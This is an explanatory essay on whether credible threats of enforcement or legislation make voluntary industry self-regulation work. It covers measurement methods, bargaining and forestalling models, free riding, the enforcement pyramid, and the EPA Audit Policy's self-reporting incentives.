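# Credible enforcement threats and voluntary self-regulation

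## What voluntary self-regulation is and how its effect is measured

Voluntary self-regulation means that companies limit the harm they do more than the law requires. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, defines it as providing public goods beyond what the law requires. A public good, such as clean river water, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Most of the research concerns pollution. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, estimate that governments run perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programs in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Food companies and health care providers have comparable arrangements, and AI companies have recently published safety commitments.

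Many researchers hold that such promises change what companies do mainly when the government might otherwise step in. The weak form of this claim is that a credible threat makes voluntary programs work better, and the strong form is that they do not work at all without one. A credible threat is a prospect of inspection, penalty or new law that a firm considers likely and costly enough to change its behavior. Coglianese and Nash make both claims in one paper. They write early on that programs work best when firms face a threat of mandatory regulation, and in the conclusion they say that even the minor effects of these programs depend on that threat.

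The weak and strong forms of the claim need different evidence. To test the weak form, a researcher has to compare programs or firms that face more of a threat with others that face less, and see where conduct improves more. The strong form is about programs that face no threat, so a single sound case of a program that worked without one would refute it, but would not refute the weak form. Successes under threat, however many, would do nothing to establish the strong form.

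Good tests of the strong claim are scarce because nearly every large polluter in a rich country faces a background threat of sanctions under existing laws. Some developing countries come closer to having no such threat. Coglianese and Nash describe how Mexican regulators, unable to enforce mandatory rules on leather tanneries, tried a voluntary program instead, but the same gaps that had made the rules futile also undermined the program. This fits the strong claim, but market pressure for cleaner production also tends to be weak in such countries, so the missing threat may not be the whole explanation.

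Success also has rival explanations. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, pooled 103 studies of 23 programs and found that the rigor of a program's internal rules drives how far its members improve. The Ecologist's *Voluntary schemes cannot replace environmental regulation*, an article on a review in which most schemes performed poorly, says schemes normally do well when there is a credible threat of regulation or when the environmental benefit closely fits the firm's commercial interest. If strict rules or commercial interest can produce success without a credible threat, the strong claim that a threat is necessary is false. But it is hard to be sure that no threat was involved, because an industry that fears a new law has a good reason to write strict rules for itself.

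### Who sets the terms

Voluntary programs differ most in who decides what the firm must do. In the simplest case a company sets its own policy, as McDonald's did when it replaced its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging (*Resources* magazine, 2007). In an industry code, a trade association writes the terms for its members, as the American chemical industry's association did with its Responsible Care program. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, found that the typical code has no numerical targets and no provisions for monitoring or sanctions. The European electricity suppliers' guidelines, for instance, begin with a commitment to take an interest in research into efficient uses of electricity.

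In a negotiated agreement, an industry accepts a target, and the government usually promises to hold back new legislation as long as the industry meets it. The Dutch chemical industry signed such an agreement, called a covenant, in 1993. It was somewhat less than voluntary, because each firm that joined took on a contract that could make it liable in a civil court, and the licensing authorities could tighten the operating license of a firm whose plans they repeatedly rejected. The remaining arrangement is a government program open to volunteers, in which a public body writes the terms and firms either accept them or don't join. Under the European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, for example, a firm that sets up an environmental management system and submits it for outside review may advertise that it has done so.

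Most writers class both company policies and industry codes as "unilateral" commitments, but the two differ in how much they encourage free riding. A company that changes its own packaging gets the credit itself. An industry code protects the reputation of every firm in the industry, or averts a law that would have bound them all, so each firm does best if the others bear the cost.

Some programs deal with compliance with existing law, which can involve two easily confused activities. Self-policing means running internal audits to find and correct one's own violations. Self-reporting means telling the regulator about a violation before the regulator finds it. A firm can audit itself without reporting what it finds, or report a violation it found by accident. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, mention American programs of both kinds. The federal workplace safety agency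 rewards self-policing by exempting firms from routine inspection if they maintain comprehensive safety management and low injury rates. The health department rewards self-reporting by offering leniency to health care providers who report their own breaches of the rules of Medicare, the public insurance program. The Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for firms that do both.

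The distinction matters because a regulator can see a report but can seldom see how good a firm's audits are. Toffel and Short therefore treat the report as a signal in the economist's sense, an act that reveals a hidden quality because only firms with that quality can bear the burden of it. Signing a code of conduct places almost no burden on a firm, so good and bad firms alike can sign. Admitting a violation is more burdensome, so it might reveal more to the regulator.

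### What the same firms would have done anyway

A program is effective to the extent that its members improve more than they would have without it. Nobody can observe how much they would have improved otherwise, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from having to estimate it.

Suppose 100 factories join a program, each emitting 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and five years later each emits 80. The agency in charge announces a 20 percent cut. Over the same period, emissions at a comparison group of similar factories that never joined fall from 100 tons to 82 each, because fuel becomes more expensive and newer machines burn less of it. The program's estimated effect is therefore 2 tons per factory, a tenth of the cut the agency announced.

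Something like this may have happened in Germany. In 1995 and 1996 German industry promised the government to use energy more efficiently. Critics cited by Börkey and Lévêque calculated that this meant improving efficiency by 1.2 percent a year between 1987 and 2005, whereas it had improved by 1.8 percent a year from 1970 to 1993. Over 18 years, the promised rate would cut the energy used per unit of output by about 20 percent, and the old rate by about 28 percent, so industry could have kept its promise while improving more slowly than before. The past trend is only a rough guide to what industry would have done without the promise, because the oil shocks of the 1970s gave firms temporary reasons to save energy.

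Companies can also pledge to meet targets they have already met. An interviewee in *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors*, a study of partnerships between governments and food companies, described a very large retailer that had met its sodium, sugar and fat targets before announcing them. Sometimes the agency does not collect the data needed to measure a program's effect. The EPA gave members of its Performance Track program public recognition and lighter inspection. But Coglianese points out in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the agency never gathered data on trends among non-members, so it could not show that the program had led to any improvement that companies would not have made anyway.

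### Who joins

A comparison group helps only if its firms resemble the members, and firms do not join at random. A selection effect is a difference between the two groups that arises because better or worse firms join a program. It can make the program look more effective than it is or hide its success. The table gives invented figures in tons per factory, starting with the example above.

| Invented case | Members, before and after | Outsiders, before and after | Members without the program | True effect |
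|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions fall everywhere | 100 → 80 | 100 → 82 | 82 | 2 tons less |
| Cleaner firms join | 60 → 48 | 100 → 95 | 48 | none |
| Dirtier firms join | 150 → 130 | 100 → 100 | 150 | 20 tons less |

In the second row, the program had no effect. Members end up emitting about half as much as outsiders and improved faster, but that is because well-run firms were already cutting emissions and joined to get credit for it. In the third row, the program removed 20 tons per factory, but members still emit more than outsiders at the end, so someone who compared only final emissions would call it a failure.

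Both patterns occur. Lenox reports a study of four trade association programs, covering more than 4,000 American firms, in which dirtier firms tended to join one program and cleaner firms another. He suspects the difference depended on whether a program had a history of expelling members who broke its rules. Mexico's Clean Industry Program resembles the third row. It attracted plants that regulators had been fining, and gave them two years free of inspection once they had carried out a plan to comply with the law. After the two years, members and non-members were equally likely to be fined. Coglianese and Nash note that this might still be a good result, if members would otherwise have gone on breaking the law more often than non-members.

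### Three statistical tools

Researchers have several ways of making the comparison fairer. In matching, they pair each member with one or more outsiders from the same industry that had a similar size, emissions and inspection record before the program began, then compare members only with their matches. But researchers can match only on characteristics that someone has recorded. Coglianese and Nash distinguish Performance Track members by the support of their managers and by how closely the organization's identity was tied to environmental excellence, and emissions databases don't include either characteristic.

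Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among outsiders from the change among members over the same years. In the first row of the table, members cut 20 tons and outsiders cut 18, which gives the correct answer of 2. The estimate is also correct in the third row, where members began much dirtier, because the subtraction removes any constant gap between the groups. The estimate is wrong in the second row, where it is 7 tons (12 minus 5), none of which the program saved. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program, which is false if members were already improving faster.

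If the threat of a law leads a whole industry to clean up, this method subtracts the outsiders' improvement from the members', which removes the effect of the threat and leaves the effect of membership. To learn whether the threat mattered, a researcher also needs to compare places or periods where it was strong with others where it was weak.

The odds ratio is used for outcomes that either happen or do not, such as a violation. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 of 100 members commit a violation, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 outsiders do, their odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 0.38. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 means that the event is less common among members. Violations in this example are half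 as common among members, so an odds ratio of 0.38 does not mean that members are 62 percent less likely to commit one. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities.

None of these tools works if firms can distort the figures they report. Research cited by Coglianese and Nash found that participants in a US government register of greenhouse gas reductions reported cuts while their emissions rose. For this reason, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) relied on toxic emissions data that plants must disclose by law. A statistically clear effect can also be small. In one of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, a private standard for environmental management, certified plants spent on average only a week less out of compliance with the law than other plants.

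### Joining, carrying out and achieving

A firm can join a program without carrying it out, or carry it out without achieving much. Börkey and Lévêque's figures for the Dutch chemical covenant show these stages separately. Of 125 firms, 114 joined and drew up plans, and the authorities approved 108 of the plans. The industry expected to meet most of its targets for the year 2000 but to have difficulty with 14 of the 62 substances covered. This last figure compares expected results with the targets, not with what the firms would have done without the covenant.

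Symbolic adoption means signing or announcing a commitment without changing practice. Lenox calls firms that do this laggards. He also describes "loners", which improve without joining, so counting signatures can overstate or understate how many firms improve. Aragon-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*, cite a finding that multinational companies that communicate more about their environmental programs make less real progress than those that communicate less. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, study the conditions under which a symbolic commitment turns into practice, focusing on how regulators enforce the law.

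A threat may also affect one stage and hardly affect another. The total effect of a program is roughly the number of members multiplied by the average improvement of each. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Britain's climate change agreements, introduced alongside an energy tax, covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all of those eligible. Yet in the case studies that Resources summarizes, the energy and climate programs with the strongest incentives did only slightly better per participant than those with the weakest, and all cut emissions by less than 10 percent, typically by about 5 percent. If the firms that join produce a twentieth of an industry's emissions, a 5 percent cut by each lowers the industry's total by a quarter of one percent. If every firm joins, the same cut lowers the total by 5 percent. A study that measured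 only the average member's improvement would find no difference between the two programs.

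## What makes a threat of regulation credible

A firm that takes a threat seriously has to estimate the likelihood and cost of the penalty or new law. Multiplying the two gives the expected cost of ignoring the threat, and a firm that cares only about money will spend up to that amount to avoid the penalty or law. The likelihood depends on whether the government has the legal power to act, can detect a breach, and has the political will to respond. The cost depends on the size of the sanction and how many years pass before the government imposes it.

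Suppose the fine for a breach is $1 million, inspectors discover half of all breaches, and the agency prosecutes one in five of those. Multiplying these three numbers gives an expected fine of $100,000, and if any of them were zero, the threat would be worthless. If the firm would pay the fine only ten years from now, and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, avoiding the expected fine is worth about $39,000 today.

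### How a threat becomes empty

The agency that negotiates with a firm often lacks the legal power to carry out the threat. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) explains that the regulator can usually propose a limit on pollution and argue for it, but only the legislature can enact it. In the 33/50 program, the EPA asked firms to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. It could not enforce that target, as *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) points out, so a firm faced no penalty for missing it, though it might still fear inspections under other laws. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017), which compares the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, finds that regulators are less credible where many bodies share power and policymaking is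 open to many participants. Divided power also weakens promises, because a firm gains little by signing an agreement with one agency if another can regulate it anyway.

A government that cannot detect what firms are doing does not know when to act. An official who relied on the misleading reports in the American greenhouse gas register, for example, would have seen no reason to threaten anyone. The EPA had better information for its 33/50 program because it had just set up the Toxics Release Inventory, a database of toxic releases from all but the smallest firms.

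Trade associations tend to lack a way to punish members that break their rules. Lenox explains that an association risks antitrust trouble if it fines its members, and that a firm facing punishment can leave the program. In its first decade, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no record of expelling members that broke its rules. Some lobster-fishing communities in New England, by contrast, effectively punish anyone who overfishes by cutting the buoys off their traps.

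In 2004, Congress had the power to limit greenhouse gas emissions, but the political will was missing. The Bush administration rejected both mandatory limits and the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set limits for rich countries. Yet 28 large companies had formed the Chicago Climate Exchange and promised to cut their emissions by 4 percent by 2006. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) treats this as a puzzle for the view that firms act only under a strong threat, and offers an explanation based on uncertainty about future campaigns.

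A threat can also be too far in the future. European carmakers agreed with the European Commission in 1998 to reduce the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars by 2008. They missed the target, and the binding limits that replaced the agreement began to apply only in 2012. A carmaker that ignored the target from the start therefore faced no penalties under those limits for about 14 years, though the delay may not fully explain the shortfall.

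### Why a firm accepts a target it could refuse

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) developed the standard model of bargaining under a threat of legislation. A regulator and a firm negotiate over abatement, the amount of pollution the firm removes. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a mandatory limit with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The firm accepts a voluntary target if meeting it costs no more than p times the cost of complying with the law, according to *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, lecture notes from SRCC, a college in Delhi, that draw on Charles Kolstad's textbook. The same abatement usually costs less under an agreement because the firm can choose its methods.

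In an invented example, a law would require a firm to abate 10 units. Abating *a* units under the law costs a²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before, and full compliance costs 50. Voluntary abatement costs 20 percent less, or 0.4a². If the law passes with probability p, the firm's expected cost of compliance is 50p. The firm therefore accepts any voluntary target that costs at most 50p, which means any target up to the square root of 125p.

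The regulator also has a minimum it will accept. Suppose each unit of abatement is worth 10 to the public, so the best law would require 10 units. That law would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 50, a net gain of 50. Since it would pass with probability p, its expected net gain is 50p. A regulator who wants the best result for society will refuse any agreement with a net gain below 50p.

| Probability of a law | Law's expected yield | Most the firm accepts | Least the regulator accepts |
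|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 units | 11.2 units | 6.9 units |
| 0.5 | 5 units | 7.9 units | 2.8 units |
| 0.1 | 1 unit | 3.5 units | 0.5 units |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row where a law is possible, the firm would accept more abatement than the law would deliver on average. Most of the difference arises because each further unit costs more to remove. At even odds, the firm expects the law to cost it 25. For the same 25, it could remove 7.1 units with certainty, because it would avoid the most expensive units that the law would require. The saving from choosing its own methods raises this to 7.9 units. If every unit cost the same, as SRCC assumes, the firm would accept at most 6.25 units at even odds, even with that saving.

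Fleckinger and Glachant show that the argument holds for any rising cost of this general shape, and add that an agreement spares the regulator the effort of pushing a law through the legislature. In their model, there is therefore always an agreement that suits both sides. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli get the same result for a single firm and find that the agreed level of abatement is generally higher when a law is more likely.

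The bottom row of the table reflects an assumption, so it is not evidence that voluntary programs do nothing without a threat. Fleckinger and Glachant define zero abatement as the point where the firm has already made every reduction that pays for itself, for example through lower bills or by attracting customers who care about pollution. Any further reduction is a pure cost, so a profit-seeking firm will not make it without getting something in return. Whether firms stop exactly at that point is a factual question.

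### Who holds the bargaining power

At even odds, the two sides could settle anywhere between 2.8 and 7.9 units. If the regulator can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for 7.9. If the firm can make that offer instead, it will propose 2.8, well below the 5 units that the law would yield on average. The regulator would still accept, because removing 2.8 units costs only about 3, compared with an expected 25 under the law, so the net gain to society is the same. Judging the agreement only by the pollution removed would therefore make it look like a failure.

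The calculation assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. A regulator who mainly wanted to announce an agreement would settle for less than the table shows.

It also assumes that a firm that signs will comply. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, note that voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so each firm must still find it worthwhile to keep its promise. The threat therefore has to last as long as the agreement. If legislators drop a bill once the industry has signed, and could not easily revive it, p falls to zero and the firm no longer has a reason to deliver anything.

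### When many firms share one threat

Dawson and Segerson use an example with two identical firms to illustrate the temptation to free ride. Each firm emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 per unit on both firms if they don't make the cut voluntarily. A firm that cuts its emissions by x units loses x² dollars.

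| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 takes part** | $96 each | $84 for firm 1, $100 for firm 2 |
| **Firm 1 does not** | $100 for firm 1, $84 for firm 2 | $64 each |

If one firm takes part, the other does better by staying out, because it keeps its $100 and still escapes the tax. But if one firm stays out, the other does better by cutting all 4 units itself, since $84 is more than $64. So exactly one firm takes part. The industry meets its target at a cost of $16, compared with $8 if the firms had split the cuts equally. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern in a general model with many firms. Some participate, others free ride, and the industry meets the target at a higher total cost than under the tax.

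A stricter target makes the arrangement fragile. If the regulator wants to reduce the total to 12 units, a firm acting alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax, so the industry may just as easily fail to meet the target.

In this example the tax is certain to follow if the firms miss the target. If the tax were only possible, free riding would raise the probability needed to make the firms act. Two firms that could bind each other to split the first target equally would each give up $4 to avoid losing $36, so they would act if the chance of the tax were above 11 percent. A firm that had to meet the whole target alone would give up $16, so it would act only if the chance were above 44 percent. A threat strong enough to make a single company or a well-organized cartel act may therefore be too weak to make an ordinary industry act.

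Small firms often stay out of voluntary agreements. Dawson and Segerson cite the European Environment Agency's finding that small and medium-sized firms tend to free ride on agreements negotiated by trade associations, which may do little harm to the environmental result but can make the agreement unstable. Firms that take part can also weaken an agreement. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds that when several firms bargain, the one with the most aggressive attitude toward environmental controls essentially determines the outcome. A government can largely avoid these problems by threatening firms individually, for instance with a tax that only non-members pay in full.

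### Forestalling a law

Firms can act before a regulator proposes an agreement. Forestalling means acting voluntarily to make a law less likely or weaker. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that people who want a law have to spend time and money organizing and campaigning for it. If firms clean up enough on their own, the remaining improvement is no longer worth a campaign, so a modest effort can avert a stricter law.

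Lyon and Maxwell's later model can be used to calculate how much voluntary effort is enough to prevent a campaign for regulation. The law in the earlier example requires 10 units and costs the industry 50. For simplicity, voluntary methods here save the industry nothing. An environmental group values every unit equally, and a campaign costs it the value of one unit. If the campaign succeeds with probability p, the group gains on average p times the value of the units still missing. It therefore does not campaign once the industry has volunteered 10 − 1/p units.

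| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Units needed to forestall it | Cost of those units | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.5 | Volunteers 3.3 units |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 32 | 25 | Volunteers nothing |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 39.5 | 45 | Volunteers 8.9 units |

When the group's campaign for a law has a low chance of success, a small voluntary effort by the industry is enough to deter the group from campaigning. When the chance is high, the industry will almost certainly have to clean up anyway, so it may as well prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing slightly less than the law would require. In between, preventing the campaign is expensive and the law is far from certain, so the industry makes no voluntary effort and risks the law being passed. Increasing the chance of success from 15 to 50 percent therefore reduces voluntary effort from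 3.3 units to none.

This is a problem for the weak claim, that a more credible threat makes voluntary programs work better. Lyon and Maxwell say their results call into question the conventional wisdom that firms need a strong and credible threat. Unlike in Segerson and Miceli's model, nobody negotiates. The industry can't trade a moderate effort for a promise not to legislate, so it gains nothing unless it does enough to satisfy the group. Even so, the stronger threat does not reduce abatement in this example. At 50 percent, the industry volunteers nothing, but the campaign yields 5 units on average, more than the 3.3 the industry volunteered under the weaker threat. A researcher who measured only voluntary effort would miss this increase.

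The strong claim holds in the model, because when the chance of success is below 10 percent, the group never campaigns and the industry does nothing. But firms seldom know how determined their opponents are. Lyon and Maxwell find that this uncertainty can lead an industry to do more, because it wants to deter even a group that can campaign cheaply. They suggest this could explain voluntary climate action at a time when no law seemed near. If so, the members of the Chicago Climate Exchange were responding to a distant threat rather than acting without one.

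### When forestalling serves the public

In the top row of the table, forestalling benefits everyone. The public gets 3.3 units for certain instead of 1.5 on average, the industry pays less than it expected to, and nobody spends anything on a campaign. The group would have campaigned if it had expected to gain, so its decision not to is some evidence that the voluntary effort was good enough.

That evidence is weak when campaigning is expensive. Suppose a campaign costs the group as much as 4 units are worth and has an even chance of success. The campaign would bring 5 units on average, but the industry can forestall it by providing only 2, at a cost of 2. The group is content because it saves the cost of campaigning. Other people who live with the pollution get 2 units instead of an average of 5.

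People may also give up on regulation too easily. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Full participation therefore solves the free-rider problem, but it also makes a weak program most useful for averting a law.

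Fleckinger and Glachant add a case in which forestalling harms the public even though everybody is well informed. In their model, the regulator decides how hard to push for a law. If the firm has already done part of the work, a law would achieve less, so the regulator pushes less hard and p falls. When a law is the only alternative, society still gains, because the firm's early effort remains even if the bill fails. But if the regulator plans to negotiate an agreement, the firm cleans up early only if this will lower the target it has to accept later, and society would have done better if the firm had waited. This conclusion assumes that the regulator's effort affects the law's chance of passing. If effort affects only the strictness of the proposed law, the firm's early action makes no difference to welfare.

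### The enforcement pyramid and the shadow of hierarchy

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, gave a similar account of enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arranged a regulator's responses to a firm in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and finally license revocation. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up if the firm refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once the firm cooperates. The base is widest because most cases should end there, but Ayres and Braithwaite argued that this will happen only if firms know the regulator can and will go higher.

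The middle levels matter because a very large sanction can be less credible than a small one. An agency whose only sanction is to close a factory will hesitate to put hundreds of people out of work, and the factory's owners know it. In a hypothetical case, closure would cost the firm $50 million, but the agency would order it in only one case out of 1,000, so the expected cost is $50,000. A $500,000 fine imposed in one case out of five has an expected cost of $100,000.

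Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The levels above that are ordinary regulations with increasingly automatic punishment. In this scheme, voluntary self-regulation is the mildest form of enforcement, and the state offers it on the understanding that it can be withdrawn.

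In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm decides by comparing costs, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought that many managers also want to obey the law or be good citizens, and that a regulator who begins with punishment can destroy this goodwill. A threat should therefore be real but stay in the background for as long as possible. The same consideration matters when firms decide whether to report their own violations.

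Political scientists call this dependence the "shadow of hierarchy". Kazama credits the idea to Fritz Scharpf, who presented it as a condition under which negotiations among self-coordinating parties work well. *Games Real Actors Could Play* (Scharpf 1994) studies negotiations inside an existing structure, such as a hierarchical organization. For example, two government departments that cannot agree know that the cabinet may decide for them. Neither can block a settlement by refusing to sign, because refusal no longer preserves the status quo. The probability p has the same function in the bargaining model.

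Kazama also describes a long dispute over how much the state still matters when networks of private and public bodies regulate. Some scholars argued that these networks had become independent and hollowed out the state. Others, drawing on many case studies, replied that governments use the networks for their own ends.

Even a credible threat does not always produce self-regulation. Meyer's *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* examines the setting of standards for intermodal transport, in which freight moves between ships, trains and trucks. The European Commission's threat to intervene was highly credible, yet the self-regulation that theory predicted did not follow. The strong claim is only that a threat is necessary, so this case does not refute it. The case does count against the assumption, common to the single-firm models, that an industry with good reason to agree will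 do so. Even in Dawson and Segerson's example, where the tax is certain and both firms would gain from sharing the work, neither has a reason to join if the other will do it alone.

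## Inspections and self-reporting: the EPA Audit Policy

The bargaining models mostly describe firms that fear legislation that has not yet passed. The EPA's Audit Policy instead lowers penalties under existing laws for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. Inspectors visit some of these firms much more often than others, and only some have received an explicit threat of punishment. Researchers can therefore test the weak claim by comparing volunteers that faced more pressure with volunteers that faced less.

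### The terms of the policy

The EPA adopted the policy in December 1995, after companies had complained for years that regulators punished them for auditing themselves. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) describe how the brewer Coors conducted an expensive audit of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that beer spilled during manufacturing was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the audit.

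A company may decide not to audit itself because opponents in a lawsuit can demand the audit records, and an employee who learns of a violation may report it. For example, a factory might keep running with a faulty scrubber, the device that cleans chimney smoke, even if the repair would be cheap, because checking the scrubber would create evidence of a violation.

Many states responded by protecting firms that audited themselves. By August 2001, 26 states had laws that kept audit documents out of court, gave immunity to firms that reported and corrected violations, or did both. The EPA considered such laws far too generous and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that passed them.

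The EPA offered reduced penalties instead. It explains that its civil penalties generally have two parts. The "gravity" part reflects how severe the violation was, and the "economic benefit" part recovers what the firm gained by breaking the law. A firm that met all nine of the policy's conditions did not pay the gravity part, but the agency could still collect the economic benefit. A firm that met every condition except having found the violation systematically had the gravity part reduced by 75 percent. The EPA also gave a loose assurance that it would not refer such cases for criminal prosecution.

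To get the full discount, a firm had to discover the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, not through monitoring the law already required. It had to disclose the violation in writing before the EPA or anyone else was likely to find it. The EPA (2000) later extended the disclosure deadline to 21 days after discovery. The firm then usually had 60 days to correct the violation, and it had to take steps to prevent another one and cooperate with the agency. The policy excluded repeat violations, breaches of an existing order, and violations that caused serious harm or might have created an imminent danger.

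Toffel and Short regard the internal auditing as the most valuable part of the bargain. The agency learns about one violation from a single disclosure, but a firm that keeps auditing itself may prevent or correct many others.

The policy attracted many more participants than most voluntary programs. According to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, the EPA counted nearly 28,000 facilities that made disclosures between 1995 and 2020. The agency refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One case involved an employee's death, and another involved a release that forced a community to evacuate.

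### When it pays to confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a violator will report itself. If the full penalty is s and the chance of detection is p, a violator that stays silent pays ps on average, so it reports if the reduced penalty for confessing, r, is no more than ps. For example, if the full penalty is $100,000 and the chance of detection is 20 percent, a firm will report when the reduced penalty is $20,000 or less. A firm that dislikes risk would pay somewhat more than that, because confessing replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one.

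Self-reporting saves the agency money. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 factories break a rule, and the agency inspects a random fifth of all the factories at $2,000 each, for a total of $400,000. If it lets violators report themselves and settle for $20,000, all 200 come forward, and it needs to inspect only a fifth of the remaining 800, for $320,000. Breaking the rule still costs a firm $20,000 on average, so violations are deterred just as well as before. Kaplow and Shavell prove that an agency can improve any system of random inspection in this way.

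The 160 inspections that remain in this example find nothing, because every violator has already confessed. If the agency canceled them to save money, p would fall to zero and firms would stop confessing, because none would accept even a small penalty. Self-reporting therefore lets the agency inspect fewer factories, but it still has to inspect some.

Kaplow and Shavell also find that some inspection is always worthwhile with self-reporting, whereas without it inspections may be so expensive that the best policy is to have none. When p is very small, the reduced penalty is very small too, so nearly everyone who gains from breaking the rule does so and reports it. That leaves hardly anyone to inspect, so the first step in enforcement costs almost nothing.

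The theory therefore supports even the strong claim about self-reporting. Firms that care only about money will not pay to report their own violations unless they might be caught. As in the bargaining models, this conclusion follows from what the theory assumes firms care about.

Unlike this scheme, the Audit Policy does not tie the reduced penalty to the chance of detection, p. Pfaff and colleagues work out what a firm should do under the policy's actual terms. Let F be the full fine and x the share of it that reflects gravity. A firm that reports and gets the full discount pays only the economic benefit, or F(1 − x). A firm that stays silent expects to pay pF. Reporting is therefore cheaper if x is greater than 1 − p. This condition does not depend on F, so a larger fine does not make a firm more likely to report.

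These terms were generous to the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries filled with sulfuric acid. The EPA waived the gravity part of the penalty, $2.38 million, leaving only the economic benefit of $52,264. GTE was therefore better off reporting if it thought the chance of detection was above about 2 percent. By contrast, a firm that saved $1 million by neglecting its pollution controls and faced a gravity penalty of $1 million would gain from reporting only if the chance of detection was above 50 percent.

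If the EPA also waived the penalty that recovers a firm's economic benefit from a violation, more firms would disclose violations, but some could profit by violating deliberately. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a firm that knows the EPA checks its smokestack every December. The firm could switch off its scrubber in January, pretend to discover this in November, and keep 10 months of savings without paying a fine.

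These calculations omit the cost of correcting the violation, which a disclosing firm had to pay. Filing a missing form costs little, while new pollution-control equipment can be expensive. This gives firms another reason to report paperwork violations and keep quiet about emissions. The calculations also assume the firm already knows about the violation. If auditing makes detection more likely, a firm may prefer not to audit, even if it would gain from reporting any violation it found.

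### Who comes forward

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently scrutinized them more closely. Kaplow and Shavell's condition predicts this, since a recent inspection reminds managers that the chance of detection is real. But inspectors tend to return to facilities with poor records, and those facilities may have more violations to disclose.

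Other researchers found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy. They compared all 551 companies that used it in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 chosen at random from those that the EPA had caught breaking federal environmental law in the same period. They concluded that regulators could do little to encourage self-policing. Large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones.

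The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Every company in that group had already come to the EPA's attention, so these companies had probably faced a good deal of enforcement too, which could hide an effect of enforcement on self-reporting. The study can show whether enforcement differs between companies that self-report and companies that get caught, but it is much less informative about whether inspections persuade companies to report violations that would otherwise have gone undetected.

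Both the theory and the evidence suggest that companies mostly report minor violations. Pfaff and colleagues compared self-reported EPA cases from 1994 to 1999 with cases the agency had found itself. Failures to report, notify or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the self-reported violations, but only 17.0 percent of those found by ordinary enforcement. Violations of the Clean Water Act's ban on unauthorized discharges made up 11 percent of ordinary administrative violations and 0.03 percent of self-reported ones. More than half of the self-reported violations fell under a single provision on notifying local authorities about hazardous substances, which almost never appeared in the EPA's own cases.

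A paperwork violation can be more serious than an illegal emission. Firefighters may be hurt if their department doesn't know that a building contains dangerous chemicals, while an illegal emission might be a slow leak of something nearly harmless. Pfaff and colleagues therefore also compared fines, using the amount proposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 for self-reported violations, $17,800 for ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 for cases the EPA took to court.

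The gap usually remained among violations of the same law. Under the main hazardous waste law, for example, the average proposed fine was $468 for self-reported violations and $20,537 for ordinary administrative cases. But for two kinds of missing chemical safety forms, fines were higher in the self-reported cases. Because fines include what firms gain by violating the law, part of the gap may reflect how little money firms save by neglecting paperwork rather than how little harm the neglect does.

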